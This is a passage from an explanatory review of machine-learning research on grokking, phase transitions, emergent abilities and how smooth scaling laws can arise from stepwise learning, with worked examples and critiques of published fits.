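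Their infinite-size limit also differs from Bi and colleagues'. In the modular addition theory, network width grows as the fourth power of the modulus, while Bi and colleagues hold the width fixed. A first-order transition in one limit doesn't imply one in the other.

### Exact exponents in a simpler model

Žunkovič and Ilievski (2024), in *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent*, treat training time as the control parameter and test error as the order parameter. They take the limit in which the number of test examples goes to infinity.

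In their simplest model, positive examples lie above 1 and negative examples below −1, and the model learns a threshold b between them. Without regularisation, the threshold moves as

b(t) = x̄ + (b(0) − x̄)e^(−t)

where x̄ is the average of the training inputs. In one of their examples, x̄ = 0.7 and b(0) = 21. The test error becomes zero when b reaches 1, at t = ln(20.3/0.3) ≈ 4.2. If the lowest positive training example is at 1.1, the training error becomes zero at t ≈ 3.9, so there is almost no delay. If it is at 6.1, the training error becomes zero at t ≈ 1.3 and the delay is 2.9. Training sets like this are very unlikely to occur by chance, and Žunkovič and Ilievski say that typical ones don't produce grokking.

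Just before the test error reaches zero, it is proportional to the time remaining, so the critical exponent is 1. When the examples instead fill two balls in D dimensions, the exponent is (D + 1)/2. The error has a true singularity in both cases, and Žunkovič and Ilievski classify both as second-order, or continuous, transitions. But the singularity comes from the sharp edges of the two classes, and it occurs even in a model with one trainable parameter. Unlike the transition in a magnet, it doesn't require many parts to change together.

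It also doesn't have to be sudden. The higher the exponent, the more gradually the error approaches zero. In an example with 128 dimensions, the exponent is 64.5, so the last part of the improvement is extremely gradual.

### Slow relaxation

In *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025) propose an explanation for the delay that doesn't require a phase transition. A liquid that cools quickly can become a glass, whose disordered molecules settle only slowly into a more stable arrangement. Zhang and colleagues treat the weights as the molecules, the training loss as the energy, memorisation as rapid cooling, and generalisation as the slow relaxation that follows.

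*Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) reports that generalising networks occupy a much larger part of the space of possible weights than memorising ones, and that the number of available networks doesn't drop sharply between the two. A bottleneck of rare intermediate networks therefore doesn't seem to cause the delay in generalising. This counts against a simple first-order account in which the whole network has to cross such a bottleneck, but the evidence may still be compatible with Rubin and colleagues' theory, where neurons can change one at a time.

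In a later conference abstract, the same group reports a toy optimiser that eliminates grokking and finds general solutions with large weight norms. This is further evidence that a network doesn't need a small norm to generalise.

*How to explain grokking* (2024) describes the delay as a random walk among networks with zero training loss, from narrow ravines to a wide valley. A random walker needs about k² steps to travel as far as k steps in a straight line. If memorisation takes 1,000 steps and the walk covers a similar distance, generalisation should take about a million, as it did in the original division run. But Nanda and colleagues' main network memorised in about 1,400 epochs and had generalised by 14,000, far sooner than the nearly two million predicted by squaring 1,400. Their network had weight decay, which can pull it in one direction, so the calculation can't be a general rule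 for the delay.

Bi and colleagues think the crossings and growing fluctuations they found fit a phase transition better than general slowness. But the two accounts mostly address different questions. A transition could determine which solution the network eventually reaches, while glass-like relaxation determines how long it takes to get there.

### Gradient avalanches

*Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (Wang, 2026) looks for a transition in the gradients, the changes calculated for each weight during training. Wang places all the weights on an artificial graph, where any weight whose gradient exceeds a high threshold passes 30% of that gradient to its neighbours. This can push the neighbours over the threshold too and start a cascade, or avalanche. If the largest avalanche grows as N^D, where N is the number of weights, D describes how avalanches scale with network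 size.

Across eight network sizes from 81 to 2,001 weights, D was about 0.90 before the jump in accuracy and 1.20 after it. The largest avalanche was therefore about 18 times as big in the largest network as in the smallest before the jump, and 47 times as big after it. Independent random gradients gave a D of about 0.99 on every graph Wang used.

The task was XOR, which asks whether two bits differ and has only four possible examples. Wang used all four for both training and evaluation, so in a typical run both accuracies jumped together at epoch 27. This is abrupt learning, and Wang acknowledges that it isn't standard delayed generalisation. Wang calls the missing test set a methodological feature that isolates the change in the gradients, but without held-out examples the experiment can't test for delayed generalisation.

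D passing through 1 is also not a singularity. Wang describes the change as gradual and doesn't show that it becomes sharper in larger networks. Wang saved gradients only every 10 epochs, so the networks that jumped earliest, around epoch 12, have only one or two measurements before the jump.

*Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026) extends the method to addition mod 59, a task with a proper grokking delay. It reports an avalanche exponent of about 1.02, averaged over a period that includes both sides of the jump. According to the paper, this isn't a single stationary exponent, so it can't be the exponent of one critical point.

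### Phase transitions in singular learning theory

Singular learning theory uses "phase transition" for a change in which region of the space of possible weights is most probable. The theory is Bayesian. It starts with a probability for every set of weights and updates these probabilities using n training examples. *Grokking: From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) gives the approximate free energy of a region as

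F ≈ nL + λ ln n

L is the lowest average loss in the region, and λ, the learning coefficient, measures the region's complexity. The region with the lowest F is the most probable. λ is low when many changes to the weights leave the loss almost unchanged. In the two-weight network whose output is abx, only the product ab matters, so increasing a and reducing b can leave the loss the same. Near a nonzero solution, λ is therefore 1/2, compared with 1 for a model in which both weights matter separately.

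Suppose, with invented numbers, that a simple region has L = 0.1 and λ = 10, while a complex region has L = 0 and λ = 30. With 500 examples, their free energies are about 112 and 186, so the simple region is more probable. With 5,000 examples, they are about 585 and 256, so the complex region is more probable. The switch happens at about 1,460 examples. This claim differs from Bi and colleagues' because the number of examples here is both the control parameter and the system size.

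In grokking, memorising and generalising networks both have almost zero training loss, so only λ distinguishes them. If the generalising region has the lower λ, the theory predicts that it is favoured at every training set size, and more strongly as the set grows. For the favoured region to change at some critical data size, the memorising region's λ would have to rise with the number of training examples. That is plausible, since Varma and colleagues found that memorising more examples requires a larger weight norm.

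In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) derive formulas for the local learning coefficient in a simple type of two-layer network. This coefficient measures λ around a particular solution. They describe grokking as a move from a memorising solution with a higher coefficient to a generalising one with a lower coefficient. In their account, the coefficient determines which solution is statistically preferred, but when the network reaches it depends on the optimiser. Ordinary training follows a single path through the space of weights, so it can stay in a less probable region for a long time.

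Researchers can also use the local learning coefficient to mark stages of training. They start from a saved version of the network, take many small noisy steps around its weights and measure how much the loss rises on average. A small rise means a low coefficient. If they repeat this for versions saved throughout training, a fall in the coefficient can reveal a move to a simpler solution while the training loss stays close to zero. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) uses this method on small networks that grok, but warns that measuring the coefficient is "extremely non-trivial" and reports tuning the sampling settings for stability. Researchers should check that a fall also appears with other reasonable settings before treating it as a new stage of training.

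## How does grokking differ from abilities that appear only in larger models?

An emergent ability is a jump in performance between separately trained models of different sizes, while grokking is a late jump within a single training run. If only the larger of two models can add three-digit numbers, that model may have improved steadily during training or it may have grokked.

Emergence and grokking are easy to confuse because researchers often give every model the same amount of training. If small models learn a skill later than large ones, training can end before the small models learn it, making the skill appear to require a larger model.

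### The original examples

Wei and colleagues collected dozens of emergent abilities from earlier work. One is answering the multiple-choice exam questions in MMLU, which cover 57 subjects. Models with about 10 billion weights or fewer did no better than guessing on average, while some with 70 to 280 billion did much better. Wei and colleagues also called a technique emergent if it helped only models above some size. Writing out intermediate steps before answering maths problems began to help Google's LaMDA at 68 billion weights. Training LaMDA to write out its working for eight-digit addition helped at just 40 million weights, so an emergent ability doesn't always need an enormous model.

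Wei and colleagues warned that the model sizes at which these abilities appear are not fixed, and that better training data could lower them. Later models confirmed this. GPT-3 needed 175 billion weights to beat chance on MMLU. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, point out that LLaMA-13B, with 13 billion weights, outperformed GPT-3 with less training compute because its developers used more text and filtered it better.

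### Pre-training loss instead of size

Du and colleagues proposed plotting abilities against pre-training loss, a language model's average loss on the text it learns to predict. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights on 2.5–3 trillion tokens each, saved a version about every 43 billion tokens, and gave each version 12 tests in English and Chinese.

On eight of the tests, including general knowledge and reading comprehension, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, all three models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. These four tests were MMLU, a Chinese exam set called C-Eval, and the school maths problems of GSM8K in English and in Chinese translation. A model's loss predicted its score regardless of its size.

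Du and colleagues also trained 28 models with 300 million to 6 billion weights on at most 500 billion tokens, and all of them stayed close to chance on the same four tests. A model with 6 billion weights could therefore be on either side of the threshold, depending on how long it had trained.

The threshold remained when the probability of the correct option replaced accuracy as the measure on MMLU and C-Eval, so all-or-nothing scoring didn't create it. The Brier score, which adds up squared errors in the probabilities, improved earlier, but before the threshold it was no better than 0.75, the score for giving four options equal probability.

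A smooth scaling law can turn this loss threshold into a size threshold. For a fixed number of training tokens, Du and colleagues write the loss of a model with N weights as

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

where L∞, N₀ and α are fitted constants. If an ability requires a loss below η, the model needs more than N₀(η − L∞)^(−1/α) weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that η = 2.2, L∞ = 1.7, N₀ is 10 million and α = 0.1. The minimum size is then about 10 billion weights. If training on more tokens lowers L∞ to 1.6, the minimum falls to about 1.7 billion.

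On this account, reaching the same loss can produce a jump either between models or during one model's training. That isn't enough to make the jump grokking, because a network that groks has already fitted its training set, while a language model at this stage usually still underfits its training text as a whole. Du and colleagues suggest that a model might fit some patterns, such as addition, while underfitting the rest. The average loss can't confirm this because it doesn't show how well the model fits any particular pattern.

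The loss threshold of 2.2 also applies only to their setup, since loss depends on the training text and how the developers split it into tokens. Many skills improve as the loss falls, so the threshold is a good predictor but doesn't explain what the models learned when they crossed it.

### How a fixed training budget can create a size threshold

Suppose that models of every size can learn a skill, but each has a plateau before it does. In this invented example, a tenfold increase in size makes the plateau four times shorter:

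| Weights | Plateau ends at step | Result after 20,000 steps | Result after 100,000 steps | Result after 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 800,000 | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| 100 million | 200,000 | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| 1 billion | 50,000 | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| 10 billion | 12,500 | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

A researcher who stops every run at step 100,000 would conclude that the ability emerges between 100 million and 1 billion weights. Stopping at step 20,000 would move the apparent threshold above 1 billion, and stopping at step 1,000,000 would leave no apparent threshold. The threshold would depend on the stopping step in the same way if the table listed grokking times instead of the ends of plateaus. Stopping every run at the same step is common, since many developers train all sizes of a model on the same number of examples, as Wei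 and colleagues note.

If every model had the same tight limit on computation, the result could even reverse, with the ability appearing only in small models. With equal batches, the computation per training step is roughly proportional to the number of weights, so the largest model in the table would need about 16 times as much computation as the smallest to reach the end of the plateau.

A researcher can check whether the threshold is artificial by training the smaller models for longer and recording when each one learns the skill. If the trend from the two largest models holds, a model with 100 million weights should learn it at around step 200,000. If it does so, the threshold came from the training budget. If several such models are still failing at step 2,000,000, a real size limit becomes more plausible, although no finite run can prove that a model would never learn. The test requires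 new runs with a longer learning-rate schedule, because developers usually shrink the weight updates toward the end of training, and continuing a finished run with tiny updates would be a poor test.

Larger models sometimes learn sooner than smaller ones, but not always. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026), a transformer with 0.53 million weights took more steps than one with 85.9 million to learn abstract patterns such as ABA and ABB. But *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) reports that a model with 35 million weights reached 80% validation accuracy before one with 130 million on most datasets. *Neurograf v1* (2026) reports that a Romanian language model with 160 million weights began to leave a plateau after about 2,000 steps, compared with nearly 3,000 for one with 560 million. Those two models also differed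 in the amount of pre-training per weight.

Induction heads formed after about 2.5–5 billion tokens in all of Olsson and colleagues' models with more than one layer, according to *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*. If model size hardly affects this timing, training all of these models on the same, larger number of tokens can't create a size threshold. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) finds that larger batches make induction heads form earlier, so the timing depends on the training recipe.

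The order in which models learn tasks is more consistent. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compared this order across model sizes and families and found an average rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 means identical order. But a small model could learn every task ten times later than a large one and still learn them in the same order, so the correlation doesn't show how size affects the delay.

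### When runs of the same size disagree

Most scaling curves use only one run at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small transformers at each of several widths and depths. They trained the networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Networks of the same size differed only in their random seed, which determines things like the starting weights. At many sizes, the networks split into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly couldn't.

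As size increased, the most common score jumped sharply, but the share of successful runs usually rose gradually. An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose that successful runs score 90%, failed runs score 5%, and larger models succeed more often:

| Weights | Chance of success | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 20% | 22% | 5% |
| 20 million | 40% | 39% | 5% |
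| 40 million | 60% | 56% | 90% |
| 80 million | 80% | 73% | 90% |

With one run per size, there is a 54% chance of seeing a single jump from 5% to 90%. The jump could come after any of the first three sizes, so two laboratories using the same recipe could report different thresholds. The average across runs is smoother but misleading, because no individual model scores 39% or 56%.

Zhao and colleagues found sudden changes in the distribution of outcomes across runs. Successful runs first appeared when the networks had at least three layers, or at least two attention heads per layer. They interpret this as the minimum capacity for the task. It was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so the size at which a typical run jumps can greatly overstate how large a model has to be.

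They found similar groups in language models. They took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights, and continued training on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When 10% of the mixture was MMLU, the 80 runs of the smaller model split into one group near 0% and another at 25% or above. Guessing gives 25%, so the runs near 0% had not even learned the answer format. The two groups were also visible in the loss.

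The larger model consistently scored around chance or better on the same mixture. But it made five passes through the data and the smaller model made only two, so size may not explain the whole difference.

The addition experiment also doesn't show whether some of the networks that failed to add 40-digit numbers would have succeeded with more training. They had learned to add numbers of the lengths they trained on, but every run stopped at step 30,000. Training them for longer could answer this question, but testing more seeds can't.

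### Why small models miss rare tasks

Some size thresholds may be real. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, argue that small models can fail at rare tasks even with unlimited training. (This is a different team from Huang, Hu and colleagues, who studied double descent.) They start from a scaling law for a model with N weights and D training tokens:

L(N, D) = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β

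Unlimited data removes the last term but not A/N^α. With their value of α = 0.46, a tenfold increase in model size reduces that term by about 65%. If the formula still holds for very long training, a larger model with enough data can therefore reach a loss that the smaller one never will. Huang and colleagues then looked for what the smaller model fails to learn.

They first trained simple networks on 32 regression tasks, some much more common than others. Each network had to compress its input into a limited number of features shared by all the tasks. They proved that the best network keeps the features with the highest utility, which is a task's frequency multiplied by the feature's importance for that task.

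In a hypothetical example, one task makes up 95% of the data and another 5%, and each uses separate features with importance 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. A feature's utility is its importance multiplied by its task's share of the data. The common task's first five utilities are 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.059 and 0.038, while the rare task's highest is 0.05. A network with room for four features therefore uses them all for the common task, and it needs room for a fifth to learn anything about the rare task. A network with room for only one feature could start to learn the rare task if it trained on that task alone, so the limit comes from competition between tasks. Longer training doesn't remove this limit. In the paper's experiments, training ten times longer than the usual 100,000 steps brought no further improvement.

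Huang and colleagues also show how a small network forgets. Suppose it has a single neuron devoted to the common task, and a rare example shifts that neuron slightly toward the rare task. Each further step on the common task removes a fraction 2η of the remaining shift, where η is the step size. With η = 0.01, about 82% of the shift is left after 10 steps and 13% after 100. By then, the network has to start almost from scratch when it sees the next rare example. A wide network can learn the common task so well that updates from that task become weak, so what it learns from rare examples can accumulate.

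To test this, they withheld the rare task for up to 1,280 steps at a time, then supplied the missing examples in one batch to keep the task's overall frequency the same. Narrow networks lost most of what they had learned during the gaps, while wide ones retained it.

They then trained OLMo language models of five sizes, from 4 million to 4 billion weights, on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text, or about 50,000 steps. They inserted two artificial tasks into this text. For these tasks, they chose 100 tokens at random and assigned each a hidden value from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, the model saw two of these tokens and had to predict a token meaning "true" if the first value was smaller than the second, and a different token otherwise. In modular addition, it had to predict the token whose value was their sum mod 100. Each task had 10,000 examples, half for training and half for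 testing.

The tasks appeared at rates from about 1,000 examples per batch to one every ten batches. Over 50,000 steps, each of the 5,000 training examples would appear about 10,000 times at the highest rate, but only about once at the lowest. The frequent tasks therefore had the small, repeated training set that grokking requires, even within a much larger stream of text.

Larger models learned the tasks at lower frequencies and also did well on the test examples. On modular addition, only the larger models grokked, and only when the task was frequent enough. Grokking and emergence can therefore occur in the same experiment. The learning curve of one large model shows that it generalises late, and comparing the finished models shows an ability that only the larger ones have.

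The OLMo models also showed signs of forgetting. Huang and colleagues inserted the same total number of comparison examples either one per batch or in larger groups, up to 100 examples every 100 batches. Larger gaps between groups led to a higher loss on the task. The researchers then used neurons that were important for the comparison task to measure whether updates from ordinary text pointed in the direction that would improve it. The cosine similarity was close to zero in the model with 1 billion weights, with a spread of 0.02, and averaged 0.10 in the model with 20 million, with a spread of 0.09. A positive average would mean that ordinary text slightly helped with the task, so the variation between batches is better evidence of interference than the average.

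These experiments support the idea that small models lose rare skills between examples, but they don't show that the small OLMo models had reached a permanent limit. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study language models trained for an unusually long time. Training the 20-million-weight model for ten times as many steps on the same mixture would show whether it behaves like the small regression networks or needs more time. If it still failed, making the task more frequent in the mixture might help, and Huang and colleagues suggest this could be more efficient than building a larger model.

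## How can smooth power laws coexist with sudden learning?

A language model's average loss can fall smoothly even if the model learns each of its skills suddenly, because the average combines a very large number of skills learned at different times. Theorists have shown that this can happen in theory and in small networks. This explanation is less certain for the scaling laws of real language models, because models that learn only gradually can also produce power laws.

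### The scaling-law formula and its fits

Huang and colleagues' study of rare tasks used the standard formula for the loss of a language model with N weights, trained on D tokens. Written with E in place of their L₀, it is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited weights and data because nobody can predict text perfectly. A/N^α is the extra loss due to the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss due to limited data. Researchers find the five constants by fitting the formula to the final losses of many training runs.

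Kaplan and colleagues' formula from 2020 was different. Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression*, give it as

L(N, D) = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^(α_D)

where N_c and D_c are fitted constants and both exponents, α_N and α_D, are below 0.1. This formula has no E, so the loss would reach zero with unlimited weights and data.

In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion weights and fitted the standard formula to the results. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of these results from the positions and colours of points in a published figure, then repeated the fit.

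| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406 | 482 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Best number of training tokens per weight | About 70 | About 20 |

The fits differ mainly because Hoffmann and colleagues' fitting program stopped too early, as they later confirmed. Unlike the original fit, the new one is consistent with the two other methods in their paper and with the 20 tokens per weight they used to train their own large model, Chinchilla. For Chinchilla, which has 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the new fit predicts a loss of about 1.97. E accounts for 1.82 of this, and the limits on size and data add about 0.08 each.

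In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) found that the formula often fits much worse than other methods and has little theoretical support. They prefer to hold N or D fixed, vary the other, and fit a separate curve for each fixed value, so that E and the exponents can change with that value.

### What the average leaves out

A scaling law describes an average over many tokens, so it doesn't specify which of them a model predicts well.

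As a hypothetical example, suppose a skill matters for one token in 10,000, and learning it reduces the loss on those tokens by 3. The average loss falls by only 0.0003, too little to notice on a scaling curve. Yet on a test of that skill, the model could go from failing almost every question to answering almost all of them correctly. A scaling law can therefore predict the average loss accurately without predicting when the model will learn the skill.

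### How sudden steps add up to a smooth curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that a model's knowledge consists of discrete units, which they call quanta. A quantum is a fact or skill that the model has either learned or not learned. They also assume that models learn the most frequently used skills first, and that the frequencies follow a power law. In the simplest version, each prediction depends on one skill, and the share of predictions that depend on skill k is

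p_k = k^(−(α+1))/ζ(α+1)

where the constant ζ(α+1) makes the shares add up to 1.

Let b be the loss on a prediction before the model learns the relevant skill, and a the loss afterwards. A model that has learned the n most frequent skills has an average loss of

L_n = a + (b − a) Σ_{k>n} p_k

When n is large, an integral gives a good approximation to the sum:

Σ_{k>n} k^(−(α+1)) ≈ ∫ₙ^∞ k^(−(α+1)) dk = n^(−α)/α

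The remaining loss, L_n − a, is therefore proportional to n^(−α). With α = 0.5, learning a hundred times as many skills reduces it by a factor of ten. The table shows why the individual steps become invisible.

| Skills learned | Remaining loss, as a share of its initial value | Effect of the next skill on the remaining loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | −38% |
| 10 | 24% | −4.4% |
| 100 | 7.6% | −0.5% |
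| 1,000 | 2.4% | −0.05% |
| 10,000 | 0.77% | −0.005% |

To get a scaling law for model size, Michaud and colleagues assume that every skill takes up the same number of weights, so n is proportional to N and the size exponent is α. For data, they assume that learning a skill requires at least τ examples of it in the training set. The last skill learned then satisfies Dp_n = τ, so n is proportional to D^(1/(α+1)) and the data exponent is α/(α+1). With α = 0.5, this exponent is 1/3, so a hundred times as much data reduces the remaining loss by a factor of only 4.6. If the time to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency, the exponent for training steps is also α/(α+1).

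Measured exponents don't fit this relation well, which counts against the model. From Besiroglu and colleagues' size exponent of 0.348, the model predicts a data exponent of 0.258, but they measured 0.366, with a standard error of 0.02. Hoffmann and colleagues' original values were closer to the prediction (0.253 predicted, 0.285 measured), so correcting the fit made the disagreement worse. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also reports that the quantization model usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. The paper's alternative, the Domino model, predicts equal exponents for size and steps. This seems closer to published results, though the paper doesn't claim that the Domino model fully describes scaling.

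The assumption that model size and data separately limit the number of skills learned may also be too simple. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) keeps the idea of discrete skills but derives a formula in which size and unique data jointly determine how many a model learns. Repeating text supplies no new rare skills, so the benefit of a larger model depends on the amount of unique text available.

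### Evidence from small networks and language models

Michaud and colleagues first tested the model on data with the structure they had assumed. They combined 500 sparse parity tasks, each with its own three hidden positions among 100 bits, and added a label to every input indicating which task applied. The task frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4. The loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped, at different times for different tasks, while the average loss fell smoothly. Each task also had an approximate minimum network size and amount of data, below which networks didn't learn it. The average loss followed approximate power laws in network size, data and training steps.

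The pattern was less clear in real text. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on about 10 million tokens in seven Pythia models. For the six smallest models, the average loss followed a power law in size with an exponent of 0.083, close to Kaplan and colleagues' 0.076. On some tokens, the loss dropped at one particular size, as the simple model predicts, but on most tokens it fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that these tokens depend on several skills. This may be true, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since enough small drops can add up to any smooth decline. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation, and that some of the sharp drops could be noise because they had only one run at each size.

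They also tried to identify individual skills. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped those whose gradients pointed in similar directions, assuming that such tokens use the same parts of the network. One group contained tokens that continue a numbered sequence. If the groups are skills, their sizes should fall with rank as a power law with exponent −1.08. The measured exponent was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. This is compatible with the theory but is a weak test of it, because any α from about 0.04 to 0.44 would fit the measurement. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* adds that the groups often don't correspond to skills that people can interpret, and that the hypothesis treats skills as independent even though some build on others.

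*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) splits the loss more finely, by individual example and by direction in weight space. It finds groups of examples that improve together at particular moments, but the average loss obscures these breakthroughs.

The largest test so far is *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, by Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026). (A different Wang wrote the avalanche study.) They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on 300 billion tokens and tracked the loss on individual validation tokens. They fitted an S-shaped curve to each token's loss and called its midpoint the token's learning time. The drops in loss had similar shapes, but their times varied widely, with many tokens learned early and progressively fewer later. By combining the distribution of learning times with a single average drop, they closely reproduced the rate at which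 the overall loss fell. The same method worked across 50 runs with 1 to 35 billion training tokens, and across 60 models with roughly 400 million to 6 billion weights.

Two of their other results suggest that learning times are more than a description of the curve. The loss on a given token fell at similar times in runs with different random seeds, which makes noise a less likely explanation. They also changed the training data partway through a run, giving more weight to texts with many tokens that a reference model had learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800. Validation loss then fell 11% faster than with the original data.

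Their evidence that each token is learned suddenly is weaker. They fitted one S-shaped curve to each token, and that curve can be as wide as necessary. The method therefore can't detect several separate drops, which Michaud and colleagues thought were typical across model sizes, and it can fit a gradual decline as one wide step.

### Models that derive both the steps and the power law

Michaud and colleagues assumed that networks learn skills suddenly. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) derives this from a model in which each skill has its own pair of weights. Each skill follows the same curve as the two-weight network that produced a plateau, but at a speed proportional to the skill's frequency, so a skill that is half as frequent takes twice as long to learn. If the kth skill's frequency is proportional to k^(−1.6), the fifth skill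 takes about 13 times as long as the first. Adding up the losses on all the skills gives power laws with the same exponents as in the quantization model, α for size and α/(α+1) for data and time.

The skills are built into this model, whereas a real network has to discover them. To allow for the time this takes, Nam and colleagues calibrated the model on a two-layer network learning a single skill. The calibrated model then predicted when a similar network would learn each of five skills as the training time, amount of data or width increased. Predicting results in advance is a better test than fitting a curve afterwards, but this test involved only five parity tasks, whose frequencies the researchers had chosen.

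*Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (Ren, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result without building in the skills. A two-layer network trained on fresh data has to learn a sum of many patterns. Every example contains all the patterns, so they differ in strength instead of frequency. If the strength of pattern p is proportional to p^(−q), with q above 1/2, the network learns it suddenly at a time proportional to p^q. Once the network has learned the first p patterns, the rest contribute a squared error proportional to p^(1−2q), so the error falls with time t as t^((1−2q)/q). For q = 1, the tenth pattern takes ten times as long as the first, and the error falls as 1/t until the network has no neurons left for new patterns. The proof requires random inputs and patterns at right angles to each other, conditions far from those of ordinary text.

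The sudden steps in these two models are abrupt learning, not grokking. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) makes the same distinction for its own experiments, where networks see their data only once.

### Power laws without any steps

Linear models can also produce power laws. Suppose that feature k has variance k^(−b), and that its share of the squared error before training is proportional to k^(−(1+c)). With unlimited data and small training steps, the error from feature k shrinks as e^(−2k^(−b)t), without a plateau. By time t, the model has learned most features up to about k = t^(1/b), and the rest contribute an error proportional to k^(−c), or t^(−c/b). With b = 2 and c = 1, a model trained for a hundred times as long learns ten times as many features and has a tenth of the error.

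Atanasov and colleagues derive the corresponding result for a limited number of training examples, P. The error is proportional to P^(−c) if there is no noise or weight decay and c is less than 2b. This result also covers kernel regression, which behaves like a linear model with a very large, fixed set of features. They note that many real datasets, including images, have power-law spectra, so the assumption is plausible. The weakness is that the features never change, as in lazy training, whereas language models presumably learn many of theirs.

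This explanation and the quantization model both predict a power law in the average loss, so finding one can't distinguish between them. Learning curves for individual skills could, since only a discrete skill should start with a plateau. The curves need a linear time axis, because a logarithmic one would make both kinds of curve look flat at first, as in the ridge regression example.

Barkeshli and colleagues challenge both explanations by showing that the data need not contain a power law. They generated random walks on a network of 8,192 points joined by about 53,000 random links, with each step going to a randomly chosen neighbour. All the points have roughly the same number of links, so neither the frequencies nor the spectrum follows a power law. Yet when two-layer transformers learned to predict the next point, their loss above E fell as a power law, with average exponents of about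 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data.

Ordinary statistics may be part of the reason. If a program just counts how often each point follows another, its estimation error adds an average loss proportional to 1/D. But Barkeshli and colleagues' exponents are much larger than those Besiroglu and colleagues found for text, so the structure of language may still determine how fast the loss falls. When Barkeshli and colleagues replaced real text with output from simpler and simpler language models, the size exponent changed steadily, while the data exponent stayed near 0.5.

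### Three uses of "power law"

Papers on grokking and scaling use "power law" for three relations that have little to do with one another.

| What follows the power law | What it varies with | What the exponent describes |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of finished models, above E | Model size, data or compute | How quickly extra resources lose their value |
| Fluctuations near a critical point | Distance from the critical point, or system size | The type of phase transition |
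| Time a run takes to generalise | A setting such as weight decay | How the delay responds to that setting |

A scaling law isn't evidence of a phase transition. In the standard formula, the loss falls smoothly as model size N grows, with no critical size at which anything diverges. The growing fluctuations that Bi and colleagues measured and the avalanche exponents in Wang's networks also don't predict the loss of a larger model.

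Whether grokking times follow a power law can depend on which setting the experimenter varies. In the ridge regression example, the wait is inversely proportional to the weight decay, which is a power law, but it doesn't follow a power law in the size of the starting weights. Making those weights ten times larger increases the wait from 4,600 units to 6,900, and making them a hundred times larger increases it to 9,200. Each tenfold increase adds 2,300 units, whereas under a power law it would multiply the wait by a constant factor.

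In neural networks, Truong and colleagues found that the grokking delay grew exponentially as they raised the weight norm, and Varma and colleagues reported that it grew faster than exponentially as the training set shrank. An extrapolation that assumes a power law could therefore badly underestimate how long a network will take to grok.

### How to test a power-law fit

Almost any smooth curve looks straight on logarithmic axes over a short enough range. Even a wide range of model sizes can be less informative than it seems, because the part of the loss that depends on size changes much less than size itself. In Besiroglu and colleagues' fit, that part is A/N^α, where N is the number of weights, and it shrinks only fivefold when N grows a hundredfold, from 100 million to 10 billion.

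The treatment of E matters even more. With unlimited data, their fit gives the following losses:

| Weights | Loss | Slope since the previous row, if E is ignored |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2.61 | |
| 1 billion | 2.17 | 0.080 |
| 10 billion | 1.98 | 0.041 |

Fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the total loss would give an exponent of about 0.06, although the formula that generated these numbers has an exponent of 0.348. Barkeshli and colleagues warn that leaving out E can easily make an exponent appear less than half its true value. Exponents from formulas with and without E, such as Hoffmann and colleagues' 0.34 and Kaplan and colleagues' 0.076, therefore aren't directly comparable.

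The fitted constants also need realistic error bars. Besiroglu and colleagues repeated their fit on 4,000 random resamples of the data to see how much each constant varied. They found a standard error of about 0.02 for the exponent that determines how the best model size grows with compute. They estimate that the interval Hoffmann and colleagues reported for the same exponent, which was only 0.001 wide, would have required about 600,000 training runs.

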